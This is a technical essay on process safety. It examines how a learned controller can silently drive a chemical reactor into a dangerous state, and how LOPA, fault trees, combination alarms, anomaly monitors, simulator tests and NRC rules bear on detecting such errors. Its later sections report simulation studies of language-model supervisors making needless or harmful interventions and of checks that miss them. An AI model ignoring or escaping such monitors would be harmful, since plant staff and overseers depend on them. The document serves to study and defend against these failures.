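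The example's objective is also unusually poor. Most companies would count unreacted feed as lost product, and a controller penalized for that loss would be much less likely to let the unreacted share rise from 5% to 21%. Many real systems would therefore probably avoid this particular mistake. That is less likely where the plant recycles unreacted material cheaply, or where the developers leave concentration out of the objective because they have no sensor for it. Even a penalty for lost product might not prevent danger, because the unreacted share could already be unsafe while the loss is still affordable.

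Another objection is that learned controllers often fail in ways that anyone would notice. *A practitioner's assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for industrial process control applications* (2023) lists what industry needs from a controller, including stability and reaching a setpoint without a lasting error. It reports deficiencies in the learned methods of the time and describes those methods as unlikely to replace PID or model predictive control. An unstable controller makes the readings swing, and a lasting error sets off a deviation alarm. Both failures are much easier to detect than the cool reactor.

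But companies can avoid many of those obvious failures with setpoint scheduling, the arrangement in the example reactor. Bloor and colleagues recommend it for well-understood processes because proven controllers then keep the plant stable. It is sensible, and probably safer overall than giving a learned controller direct control of every valve. It also makes the remaining errors more likely to be steady, plausible setpoints. In the example reactor, the ordinary loops would hold the temperature at 60 °C and the feed at 10 with no visible sign of trouble.

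## What the loss of detection does to the calculated risk

When a controller error produces no visible sign of trouble, there is no basis in a LOPA for crediting the operator with the usual tenfold risk reduction. The effect on the calculated risk depends on whether the error causes the accident directly or only makes a later failure more dangerous.

### Four steps that must all succeed

An operator prevents an accident only by completing a chain of steps. The chance of success is therefore a product:

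*P*(success) = *s* × *n* × *u* × *a*

- *s* is the chance that a signal appears in time.
- *n* is the chance that the operator notices it.
- *u* is the chance that the operator understands it.
- *a* is the chance that the operator finishes the right action in time.

The operator's probability of success is the product of the probabilities of success at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 1 minus that product. If each of four steps succeeds 98% of the time, the operator succeeds 92% of the time and the PFD is 0.08, close to the usual value of 0.1.

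*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* divides the operator's task into observing, diagnosing, planning and acting, all of which must happen before the process passes the point of no return. Training and drills can improve each step, but they do not affect *s*.

| Chance of a signal in time | PFD, other steps at 98% | PFD, perfect crew |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.50 |
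| 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 |

The PFD can never be lower than 1 − *s*, where *s* is the probability that a signal appears. If *s* is below 0.9, the PFD stays above 0.1 even with a perfect crew, and as *s* approaches zero, the PFD approaches 1.

For the cool reactor at full feed, the product is close to zero even if the analyst counts the pair of readings on the screen, 60 °C and a feed of 10, as a signal. In that case *s* is not zero, but *u* has to be very low.

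### When the controller failure causes the accident

Suppose the controller wrongly shuts the cooling valve during a run of the hotter grade. The operator gets the 95 °C alarm, and a trip stops the feed at 100 °C. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2003) advises in its guidance on IEC 61511 that such an alarm should not share a sensor with the control loop or the trip. The reactor therefore needs three temperature sensors.

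| | Operator credited | Operator not credited |
|---|---|---|
| Controller failures a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Operator's PFD | 0.1 | 1 |
| Trip's PFD | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Decompositions a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The trip works here because only about 1% of the material is still unreacted at 100 °C, and that remainder can warm the contents by only about 4 °C more.

*Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* (Beedle, 2020) gives typical company targets for one hazardous event as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. With the operator credited, the reactor only just meets the least strict target, 1 in 10,000. Without that credit, the calculated frequency is ten times too high, and the site would need another protection layer or a trip that fails only one time in 1,000.

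The same choice affects Beedle's own example, a vessel that can overfill and burst when its level control loop fails. Beedle gives the loop's high-level alarm no credit against the loop's failure, and finds that the site needs a trip with a PFD of 0.0083. If Beedle had credited the alarm, a PFD of about 0.033 would have seemed enough, and the site could have installed a trip four times as likely to fail on demand.

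### When the failure waits for a second one

In the cool reactor, the controller error does no harm by itself. The contents decompose only if the cooling water fails while the settings are dangerous.

An analyst cannot multiply the two failure rates. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) points out that a LOPA scenario can contain only one frequency, because multiplying two would give a result per year squared. The analyst therefore has to convert the controller's failure rate into the probability that the reactor is already in the dangerous state when the water fails.

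If the controller fails *L* times a year and each failure goes unnoticed for an average of *T* years, the reactor spends a share of about *L* × *T* of its time in that state. This gives:

Decompositions a year ≈ *C* × *L* × *T*

*C* is the number of cooling failures a year. The approximation works as long as *L* × *T* is well below 1. If nobody ever found the error, the frequency would level off at *C*.

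A rate of 0.1 for cooling failures is an ordinary value. Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, reproduces a draft annex to IEC 61511 with a worked example for a polymerisation reactor. The plant had lost cooling water once in 15 years, and the team used once in ten to be cautious. With 0.1 for both rates, the example reactor's results are:

| Time the dangerous state goes unnoticed | Share of time in that state | Decompositions a year |
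|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.0006% | 6 in 10 million |
| 12 hours | 0.014% | 14 in a million |
| 7 days | 0.2% | 2 in 10,000 |
| 30 days | 0.8% | 8 in 10,000 |
| 1 year | About 10% | About 1 in 100 |

This formula does not include the operator's PFD. The operator affects the result only through *T*, which starts when the settings become dangerous, about seven and a half hours after the controller begins lowering the temperature. Correcting the setpoint before then removes the risk from that error. To match the 1 in 10,000 of the first case, people would have to find errors an average of about three and a half days after they become dangerous.

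If the site relies on a periodic check, *T* is about half the interval between checks, because an error can start at any point in the interval. A perfect check every 30 days would give about 4 in 10,000, plus a little for the time needed to get the result and correct the settings.

### Why the trip may not help

The formula includes no credit for the trip that stops the feed when the water fails. The trip's PFD of 0.01 measures how often it fails to stop the feed. In the cool reactor, the trip stops the feed, but the unreacted material already in the vessel can still cause decomposition. The high-temperature trip has the same limitation because it also only stops the feed.

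Each trip therefore has an effective PFD of 1. The operator has too little time after the water fails to earn credit either.

An ordinary LOPA for loss of cooling would multiply 0.1 cooling failures a year by the trip's 0.01 probability of failure and get 0.001 decompositions a year. Controller errors that last 30 days add another 0.0008 a year, which nearly doubles the risk. The LOPA would miss this addition even if all its figures were right for normal production.

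Analysts make a related mistake with batch reactors, according to Bridges and colleagues. In their example, loss of cooling causes a runaway reaction only during two critical hours of an eight-hour batch. Some analysts count only the cooling failures that begin in those two hours. But the cooling may have failed earlier without anyone knowing, in which case the operators find out when the reaction runs away. Bridges and colleagues accept the shorter exposure time only if, before the critical phase begins, the site confirms that the cooling works.

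### Where the figure of 0.1 failures a year comes from

The usual failure rate for a control loop comes from a rule in IEC 61511. Under its first edition (IEC, 2003), analysts may not assume that a BPCS has fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour unless the BPCS meets the standard. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, this is about 0.09 failures, which analysts round to 0.1.

The rule separates two classes of equipment and was not calculated from loop failures. IEC explains that any lower rate would fall within the range set for safety systems, and that the limit prevents too much confidence in systems that do not meet the standard's requirements. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, says the rule is probably the most argued-over sentence in the standard.

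The fuel storage guidance applies the limit even if a site's own records look better, partly because staff may change ordinary control software without the strict checks a safety system would get. This concern seems at least as serious for a learned controller, since retraining can change its behaviour throughout its operating range.

Beedle thinks 0.1 dangerous failures a year is generally too high for a conventional loop. At that rate, a site with 200 loops would have a dangerous failure about every two and a half weeks, which sounds very unreliable. Beedle informally questioned LOPA teams, looked at how often safety systems had to act, and concluded that 0.1 was towards the upper end of the rates observed. Gradual drift is also more common than sudden failure, and staff often have time to correct it. Beedle still uses 0.1, but wants teams to remember that the result is probably cautious.

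This reassurance does not apply to the cool reactor, where the danger is a gradual change that staff may not recognise as a fault. The limit in IEC 61511 only stops analysts from claiming fewer than 0.1 failures a year, and a learned controller's true failure rate could be higher.

Operating experience can't yet settle the question. Four years without a failure, as reported at Yokkaichi, would be compatible with a rate of up to about 0.75 a year at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 a year would take about 30 years without a failure, with hidden errors counted as failures. Bridges and colleagues find similar gaps in the data for conventional loops, where sites may have too few operating years or ignore failures that staff corrected before they caused trouble.

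A constant yearly failure rate may also be the wrong model. A learned controller can repeat the same error whenever the same conditions return, so its failure rate depends on how often those conditions occur. After a change of raw material, an error that had never happened could start happening weekly. IEC acknowledges that many failures with systematic causes, such as design errors, can only be assessed qualitatively.

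The learned controller also adds to the existing risk. Under setpoint scheduling, the ordinary loops still fail at their own rate, and wrong setpoints from the learned controller are an additional cause for the LOPA to include.

### If the true rate is ten times lower or higher

The results in both cases scale with the controller's failure rate:

| Controller failures a year | Direct cause, operator credited | Direct cause, operator not credited | Hidden for 30 minutes | Hidden for 30 days |
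|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 18 million | 1 in 12,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 120 |

A site could not claim the first row for an ordinary BPCS, whatever its records showed.

The risk grows by a factor of 100 from the first row to the last, and by a factor of 1,440 as the duration of a hidden failure increases from 30 minutes to 30 days. For hidden errors, the time to detection can therefore matter more than a very uncertain failure rate. A site can also influence detection time more easily, since a scheduled check can limit *T* even when nobody knows *L*.

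At still higher rates, simple multiplication overstates the accident rate. Suppose the controller caused ten dangerous upsets a year, the operator got no credit and the site tested the trip once a year. Multiplying 10 by the trip's 0.01 probability of failure on demand gives 0.1 accidents a year. Bridges and colleagues would instead use the trip's own failure rate, about 0.02 a year, because such frequent upsets soon expose a failed trip.

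The very small numbers are not very reliable. Bridges and colleagues say that individual LOPA inputs are usually uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, and they regard any result below 1 in 10,000 a year as "meaningless and not supportable". They compare LOPA with licensing calculations for nuclear plants, which predicted one core meltdown per million reactor-years. They count eight meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, or five if only published cases are included. The 6 in 10 million for a 30-minute error is therefore best read as small compared with the other causes.

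The errors may not cancel out, because the same management controls affect every factor. A site that tests its learned controller poorly may also be slow to notice the controller's mistakes, which would make both *L* and *T* too low in the calculation.

Other assumptions can make a LOPA too pessimistic. Beedle recalculated the vessel example with less strict assumptions about independence, human error and equipment failure, and the estimated risk of a death fell by a factor of 4,000. Beedle still recommends keeping the rules and looking critically at the result. For the example reactor, comparing detection times is more useful than any single frequency in the table.

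### What a fault tree adds

LOPA was not designed for hidden states. It follows one cause through a series of independent protections, while the cool reactor scenario requires two failures that overlap in time. IEC's guidance says that a fault tree is often necessary when severe harm results only from simultaneous failures, and Bridges and colleagues require a fault tree or an event tree when protection layers are not independent.

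A fault tree starts with the accident and works back through its causes. For the cool reactor, the top event is "contents decompose after the water fails". Below it, an AND gate joins "cooling water fails" to "too much unreacted material in the vessel". An OR gate lists the ways the second condition can arise, including a learned controller's error, an operator's wrong entry and a biased temperature sensor. The analyst can give each of these causes its own rate and detection time and add the results, while a LOPA for the learned controller alone would cover only one cause.

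A fault tree can also include causes that the two failures share. Bridges and colleagues list high outdoor temperature among the causes of inadequate cooling, and the same heatwave might lead a learned controller to choose unusual settings. If the reactor were in the dangerous state for this reason during one cooling failure in 100, this would add 10 decompositions in 10,000 years. Independent failures that last 30 days add only 8 over the same period. *C* × *L* × *T* does not count the decompositions that result from a shared cause.

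But a fault tree includes only the branches somebody thinks to draw, so it can miss this hazard just as a HAZOP can. The tree also needs a value for *T*, which a HAZOP entry that reads "operator notices" does not provide.

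## Measures that could make the failure detectable

To shorten the detection time, a site has to give the operator a signal that the ordinary alarms do not provide. The main test case is the cool reactor, whose settings become dangerous about seven and a half hours into the controller's eight-hour drift.

### Limits on combinations of values

Ordinary limit alarms check the temperature and the feed separately. A combination limit takes both readings and calculates whether they are safe together. For the example reactor, a useful result is the temperature the contents would reach if the cooling water failed and the trip stopped the feed:

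Temperature after cooling fails = current temperature + 300 °C × unreacted share

The unreacted share comes from the formula given earlier. The result is normally 95 °C for the hotter grade, and the contents decompose at 120 °C. Suppose the site sets an alarm at 105 °C. For the operator, this amounts to a lowest permitted temperature for each feed rate:

| Feed, cubic metres an hour | Lowest temperature without an alarm |
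|---|---|
| 2 | 55 °C (the existing low alarm) |
| 5 | 56 °C |
| 8 | 64 °C |
| 10 | 68 °C |

In the cool reactor, this alarm sounds after about five hours, which leaves two and a half hours before the settings become dangerous. The written response should be to cut the feed, because raising the temperature first would make the accumulated material react faster.

Random scatter would cause very few false alarms. If the sensor reads too low, the formula starts from a lower temperature but includes more unreacted material, and near 80 °C these two errors almost cancel. Even a reading 6 °C too low raises the calculated temperature only from 95 to 97 °C. Most unwanted alarms would come from grade changes. An operator who switches to the cooler grade by lowering the temperature first will set off the alarm, as it should, but reducing the feed first avoids this.

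The calculation depends on an accurate temperature reading. If the sensor reads 5 °C too high, the alarm still sounds after five hours, but by then the true result is 116 °C and only half an hour remains. The site also has to know about the hazard before it can write the formula. If it does, it can also have the control system reject unsafe pairs of setpoints, much as rule-based limits restrict the controller at Yokkaichi.

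### Heat and mass balance alarms

A heat balance alarm automates the comparison an operator would otherwise make by hand. It uses the same coolant and feed readings to calculate the heat released as a percentage of the heat expected at the current feed rate.

A threshold of three standard deviations is a fall of 15%, given the standard deviation of 5% assumed earlier. In the cool reactor, the alarm would sound about six minutes before the settings became dangerous. It would give about one false alarm every five days if the check ran every ten minutes.

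Averaging six independent checks over an hour reduces the standard deviation to about 2% and the threshold to 6%. The alarm then sounds after about four and a half hours, with roughly one false alarm a month. But averaging reduces only random error. A coolant meter that always reads 6% low would keep the alarm on permanently, and one that always reads 6% high would hide half of a 12% fall.

A total mass balance would not detect this failure, because all the liquid that enters the reactor also leaves it, whether or not it has reacted. It is better suited to detecting a vessel that is filling unnoticed. If the inlet and outlet meters each have a standard deviation of 2% at a flow of 10 cubic metres an hour, a difference of about 0.85 cubic metres an hour between their readings is enough for an alarm, and a blocked outlet produces a difference of 10.

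The same approach works for any two readings that should move together. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) subtracts the starting difference between two linked readings from their present difference. If two temperature sensors both read 80 °C and later read 80 and 75, the result is 5 °C. Alhazmi reports such a mismatch only when it exceeds two standard deviations. That threshold is reasonable for an entry in a summary, but an alarm that used it and was checked every ten minutes would sound about seven times a day by chance.

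### Comparison with a reference controller

A reference controller is a simple rule, such as the recipe for each grade, that runs alongside the learned controller without controlling any equipment. It receives the same inputs and calculates the setpoints it would have chosen. An alarm sounds if the two controllers' setpoints differ by more than a fixed limit. With a limit of 10 °C, the alarm in the cool reactor sounds after four hours.

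This measure catches any large departure from the recipe, including ones that nobody has thought of. But companies install learned controllers because they depart from the recipe. In the earlier example, the controller made about 730 sound but surprising moves for each wrong one. If one in 20 of those sound moves exceeded the limit, the operator would get a false alarm about every ten days, or about 36 for each real error.

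Another possible reference is the plant's predicted behavior if no action is taken. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested software agents on a simulated plant. One check projects the effect of each proposed action 30 minutes ahead and compares it with taking no action. It rejects the action if a protective limit would be crossed, or if the smallest safety margin would fall by more than 0.2 on a scale where 1 is normal operation and 0 is the limit.

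That rule would be weak against a slow drift. Suppose the example site applied it to the temperature projected after a cooling failure, with a margin of 1 at 95 °C and 0 at 120 °C. No half-hour step in the cool reactor uses up more than about 0.15 of the margin, so the check would accept each step until the projection reached 120 °C. The site needs a fixed limit set safely below 120 °C as well as a comparison with the previous state.

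### Warnings about unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also compare current readings with a model built from normal operating data and warn when they do not fit. Vyas and Mercangöz use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds patterns in how readings usually vary together. Its *T*² statistic measures how far the plant has moved from its average along those patterns, and its *Q* statistic measures how far the readings depart from them.

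The example reactor shows why both *T*² and *Q* matter. Suppose the monitor was trained on equal amounts of data from the two grades, in which a high temperature goes with a high feed and a low temperature with a low feed. At 60 °C with a feed of 10, one reading is as far below average as the other is above it. These deviations cancel in *T*², which is close to zero, so the reactor looks average by that measure, but *Q* is about 100 times its usual value. With a threshold of three standard deviations, *Q* would give a warning at about 74 °C, two and a half hours into the drift.

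No engineer had to know about the unreacted material for this to work. However, the monitor detects unfamiliar conditions rather than dangerous ones, and 74 °C with full feed is fairly safe. It would give the same warning for a new and better way to run the plant, and no warning if its training data already contained the bad combination.

The Vyas and Mercangöz monitor takes 42 values every 30 seconds, including the outputs of eight conventional controllers, so it can detect when a controller is making unusually large corrections to keep a reading steady. In four tests, it confirmed a biased pressure sensor after 1 minute, a loss of condenser cooling after 1.5 minutes, a failed pump after 2 and a slowly degrading valve after 8.5. The sensor result is encouraging because, in a separate simulation, the same bias took more than three hours to stop the plant. But the bias was large, at 1.2 bar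 on a normal pressure of 3 bar.

Neither number crossed its threshold before the faults began, but the four tests had only 15 minutes of normal operation each, so this is weak evidence about false alarms. Each threshold is set so that about 1% of normal samples exceed it, which would be 29 a day. The monitor therefore raises an alarm only after three in a row. If the samples were independent, false alarms would be about a year apart, but successive plant readings tend to be similar, so the real interval would be shorter.

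### Independent measurements and laboratory samples

The measures so far mostly rely on the readings the controller already uses. A second temperature sensor would reveal a bias in the first, and it would cause few false alarms because both sensors measure the same real fluctuations. It would not help with the cool reactor, where the temperature reading is correct.

A laboratory sample measures the hazard itself, the unreacted share. If the measurement has a standard deviation of half a percentage point and the normal value is 5%, a limit of 6.5% would give one false alarm in about 740 samples, or one every four months at six samples a day. The cool reactor passes 6.5% after about an hour and a half. On the four-hourly schedule used earlier, the result arrives between two and a half and six and a half hours into the drift, which is always in time but sometimes by only an hour. If the controller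 made the same change in one hour, the result would usually arrive too late.

### Trips that share nothing with the controller

Koelemij argues that AI should not be able to change trip settings or shutdown logic, or suppress a safety function. This protects a trip from the controller, but the trip also has to act on the right quantity, and the example reactor's existing trips do not.

A trip based on the temperature the contents would reach if cooling failed would work better. If it stopped the feed when this calculated temperature reached 110 °C, it would act six hours into the drift, while the cooling water was still running. The unreacted share would fall back to 5% in about 12 minutes if the contents stayed at 65 °C. False trips reduce production, so the sensors should be reliable, and perhaps two should have to agree before the feed stops.

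The measures differ in what they detect. Besides the cool reactor, the table includes two other failures: a temperature sensor that suddenly reads 5 °C too high during the hotter grade, and dirt on the cooling surfaces, whose effect is hidden because the controller opens the cooling valve to compensate.

| Measure | Cool reactor at full feed | Sensor reads 5 °C high | Dirty cooling surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
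| Combination limit | 5 hours | No warning | No warning |
| Heat balance, hourly average | 4.5 hours | No warning | No warning |
| Comparison with the recipe | 4 hours | No warning | No warning |
| Monitor for unfamiliar inputs | 2.5 hours | Only if other readings disagree | Yes, if it includes the valve position |
| Second temperature sensor | No warning | At once | No warning |
| Laboratory sample | 2.5 to 6.5 hours | Usually 1 to 5 hours | No warning |
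| Trip at 110 °C | Stops the feed after 6 hours | No action | No action |

No single measure in the table covers all three failures, so a site would need at least two, chosen using a list of the errors its controller could plausibly make.

### Detection on the Tennessee Eastman plant

Researchers often compare detection methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant published in 1993. Among its standard faults, faults 3 and 9 change the temperature of a feed, and fault 15 makes a cooling water valve stick. These three are hard to detect because the control loops correct for them so well that the readings hardly differ from those in normal operation. Standard statistical monitors flag them barely more often than they flag fault-free data.

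These faults closely resemble a within-range failure, so a method's score on them is more informative than its average over all the faults. Any such score needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate. The usual data have one sample every three minutes, so a method that flags 5% of normal samples would produce 24 false alarms a day, and could achieve a 5% detection rate on any fault by chance.

Alhazmi used a revised version of this plant to test language models as supervisors above the conventional control loops. At each decision, a model received a written summary of the plant's state and could change setpoints, switch on control functions that engineers had prepared, run predefined procedures or do nothing. Alhazmi ran each of four model configurations through 13 scenarios three times, with different measurement noise each time.

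The content of the summary made a large difference. The first version gave the distance to each safety limit but listed the production targets only as raw numbers next to the measurements. In one scenario, the plant was supposed to reduce one component of its product from 54% to 40%. The main model took no action in any of the three runs, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. Alhazmi then added a line stating the gap between target and measurement. With the same instructions, the same model acted in all three runs, and the gap fell to 0.2 percentage points.

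The summary had contained both numbers from the start, so the model only had to subtract one from the other. This was one scenario with one model, but it supports calculating and displaying important quantities. Operators likewise should not have to derive the unreacted share from a temperature and a feed rate.

The models also intervened in 40 of 60 runs that needed no action. Only one of those interventions shut the plant down, but a supervisor that reacts to two-thirds of harmless disturbances is a poor source of alarms. A conventional advanced control scheme made no needless interventions, kept the plant running in all 39 of its runs and achieved higher production than any of the models.

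In three of the 156 runs with language models, the sequence of actions upset the liquid level in one vessel and shut the plant down 11 to 22 hours into the run. Every action carried out in those runs had passed a check that simulated the next six hours. The check had an exact copy of the plant's state and advance information about the disturbance. A real site would have neither, so its checks would probably miss more.

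### Alarms and agents in OperAItor

OperAItor has a more complete control room. Its simulated plant makes acetone and has 22 alarms and 11 independent trips. Vyas and Mercangöz tested 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which stopped the plant if nobody intervened. In the main tests, three of the four language models reduced the number of stops to between five and eight.

With no check on its actions, the fourth and smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, stopped the plant in 13 scenarios. When a second call to the same model judged each proposal, the number rose to 15. Fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure reduced it to seven. These differences come from single runs, and the setups also differed in how they planned actions. Still, they fit the older rule that a check is worth little if it shares the weaknesses of what it checks.

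A sensible-looking action can make a hidden fault worse. In one scenario, a drum was leaking and an unchecked agent lowered the drum's level setpoint. The control loop then drew off more liquid, and the plant stopped after about 23 minutes, whereas it would have run for about 46 with no agent.

The results probably overstate the agents' performance in some respects. The simulation paused while they decided, although an average decision took between 8 seconds and almost 7 minutes. The digital twin used to test actions was a perfect copy of the plant. The trips read the plant's true state, so a faulty sensor could not disable them. On the other hand, all four models were small, and much stronger ones were available by late 2026. The benchmark also had no human operators and counted plant stops, most of which occur when a protection system works as intended.

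Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations, because real failure data are scarce. Amblard, Groll and colleagues (2026) simulated an ethylene oxide plant for the same reason in *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning*. Their system learned readable rules for recognising failures and could outperform two standard machine-learning methods. An engineer can check such rules, which is an advantage, but the method sorts each reading into ranges such as low, normal and high. In the paper's simplest illustration, anything from half to one and a half times the usual value counts as normal, so a reactor at 60 °C instead of 80 °C would count as normal. Narrower ranges would help but would cause more false alarms.

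### Testing the crew with hidden failures

Someone still has to understand a monitor's signal and act on it. A good test of this would run on a simulator of the plant with the learned controller connected. Unlike drills that start with a card naming the alarm, it would give the crew no warning that anything was wrong.

People who did not design the monitors should choose the failures, which might include the slow drift to 60 °C, a biased sensor and dirty cooling surfaces. They should also include some unusual but sound controller moves, because a crew that stops the controller whenever it does something unexpected would catch every failure but be of no use in production. Observers would record when somebody first questioned the controller, when the crew identified the problem and when the plant was safe again.

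The number of tests needed depends on the failure rate being claimed. Bridges and Clark double the failure rate to account for real stress, so a claim of one failure in ten would need a rate below 5% in the tests. Showing that would take 59 tests without a failure. If every test ran the full eight-hour drift, this would take about 470 hours on the simulator. Starting each test at hour four would halve the time, but the crew would not see the first half of the drift.

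The site should then credit only the detection performance the crews achieved. If they missed 12 of 60 failures, the observed miss rate would be 20%, or 40% after allowing for stress, and the operator response would receive no credit in a LOPA. Even a perfect score would apply only to failures like those tested, and crews on a simulator expect trouble more than crews on a quiet night shift do.

### How nuclear regulators credit manual action

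The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already has a procedure for much of this. The NRC considers it essential that staff can detect the failure of a digital system and switch to a backup. A plant may count on staff to do this only after a staged review, described in the human factors chapter of the NRC's review plan (NRC, 2016).

The applicant first calculates the time available from the plant's response, and the time required from a written sequence of operator actions. The time available has to exceed the time required by a margin. One acceptable margin is the longest time needed to recover from any single plausible operator error. If the two times are less than 30 minutes apart, NRC staff look more closely. The analysis may use only the alarms, displays and equipment that would still work during the event, and it has to assume the minimum crew.

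People who did not do that analysis then check it. Finally, all the plant's operating crews perform the actions in real time on a simulator that reproduces their own plant. For failures of digital protection systems, the simulations should include a range of digital faults and failed displays. The crews' average time must not exceed the estimate, and every crew must finish within the available time with the margin included. If they cannot, the applicant has to change the design and should consider automating the actions. Plants that pass must keep monitoring whether their operators can still meet these time limits.

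This test is much stricter than taking a PFD of 0.1 from a table, because one slow crew is enough to fail it, whereas a PFD averages over crews.

A second document, NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), deals with design defects that disable several digital systems at once. It accepts manual action as a backup on four conditions:

- The applicant has shown, by a process like the one above, that the action is feasible and reliable.
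- The equipment the operator uses is unlikely to fail from the same cause as the digital system.
- That equipment is accessible, works under the conditions of the event and is of adequate quality.
- The displays and controls are good enough to keep the plant within its operating limits.

Under the second condition, for example, the manual controls should connect downstream of any equipment the defect could affect. The example reactor's operator would fail this condition if they could stop the feed only by typing a new setpoint into the layer the learned controller runs on.

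The same document accepts testing as proof that a digital system has no hidden defects only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs. NRC staff note that only a few simple digital designs can be fully tested. A learned controller with dozens of continuous inputs has far too many possible input combinations to meet that standard.

The comparison is limited because both documents guide NRC reviewers, who apply them mainly to safety functions, not to controllers that optimise production. Nuclear plants also have full simulators and licensed crews, which many chemical sites lack. A chemical company could still follow the same order of steps without copying everything the nuclear industry does. It would establish how much time operators have to respond, have independent people check the analysis, test every crew with injected failures, and automate the response if any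 crew is too slow.

### Rules written for AI

AI-specific rules require human oversight but don't require proof that it works. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The article sets no detection time or failure probability.

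It may not apply to the example reactor. The Act's high-risk categories include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and safety components of certain regulated products. A controller that only chooses setpoints to save energy in a chemical plant could fall outside these categories. As adopted in 2024, the Act set start dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

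In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several other countries published principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to keep people responsible for safety and to plan for the AI to fail safely. The guidance is voluntary, and a site could follow it and still list "operator notices" as a safeguard in its hazard review.

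### A reduced credit or none

Specialists who would give no credit for operator detection can argue that monitors would miss too many of the controller's errors. Suppose a site's monitors produce a timely signal for 80% of the dangerous errors its controller could make, and the crews respond correctly to 90% of those signals. The operator then prevents 72% of the errors, so the PFD for all controller errors is 0.28, too high for any credit in a basic LOPA. Even with a perfect crew, it would be 0.2. The 80% would itself be a guess, since nobody can list all the errors a learned controller might make.

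Koelemij argues similarly from the general process safety principle that protection has to work without relying on any controller, human or automatic, because every controller can eventually be wrong. On this view, the money for monitors and simulator tests would be better spent on an independent trip.

The case for a reduced credit is that responding to a combination limit is an ordinary alarm response once the limit has its own sensors and a written procedure. The operator responds to a specific signal, unreacted material being too high, by cutting the feed, and has more than two hours before the settings become dangerous. The same alarm would earn credit if an operator had typed in the wrong temperature, so it would be inconsistent to refuse credit just because a learned controller caused the problem.

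The calculated difference is considerable. The next table is based on the earlier result for errors that last 30 days and on the assumption that errors the safeguard misses still last that long on average.

| Safeguard against the cool reactor | PFD | Decompositions a year from this error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8 in 10,000 |
| Alarm with a partly successful response | 0.3 | 2.4 in 10,000 |
| Alarm with a tested response | 0.1 | 8 in 100,000 |
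| Independent trip at 110 °C | 0.01 | 8 in a million |

An analyst could still include the PFD of 0.3 in a fault tree, which would reduce the risk from this error by 70%. The trip is ten times better than the tested alarm, so a site that can afford the trip has little reason to rely on the alarm alone for a hazard this severe.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the credit is for. A tested response to one named error can deserve credit, but the case for refusing it is stronger when the entry is the general "operator notices controller failure", which covers errors that no monitor detects and no crew has practised handling.
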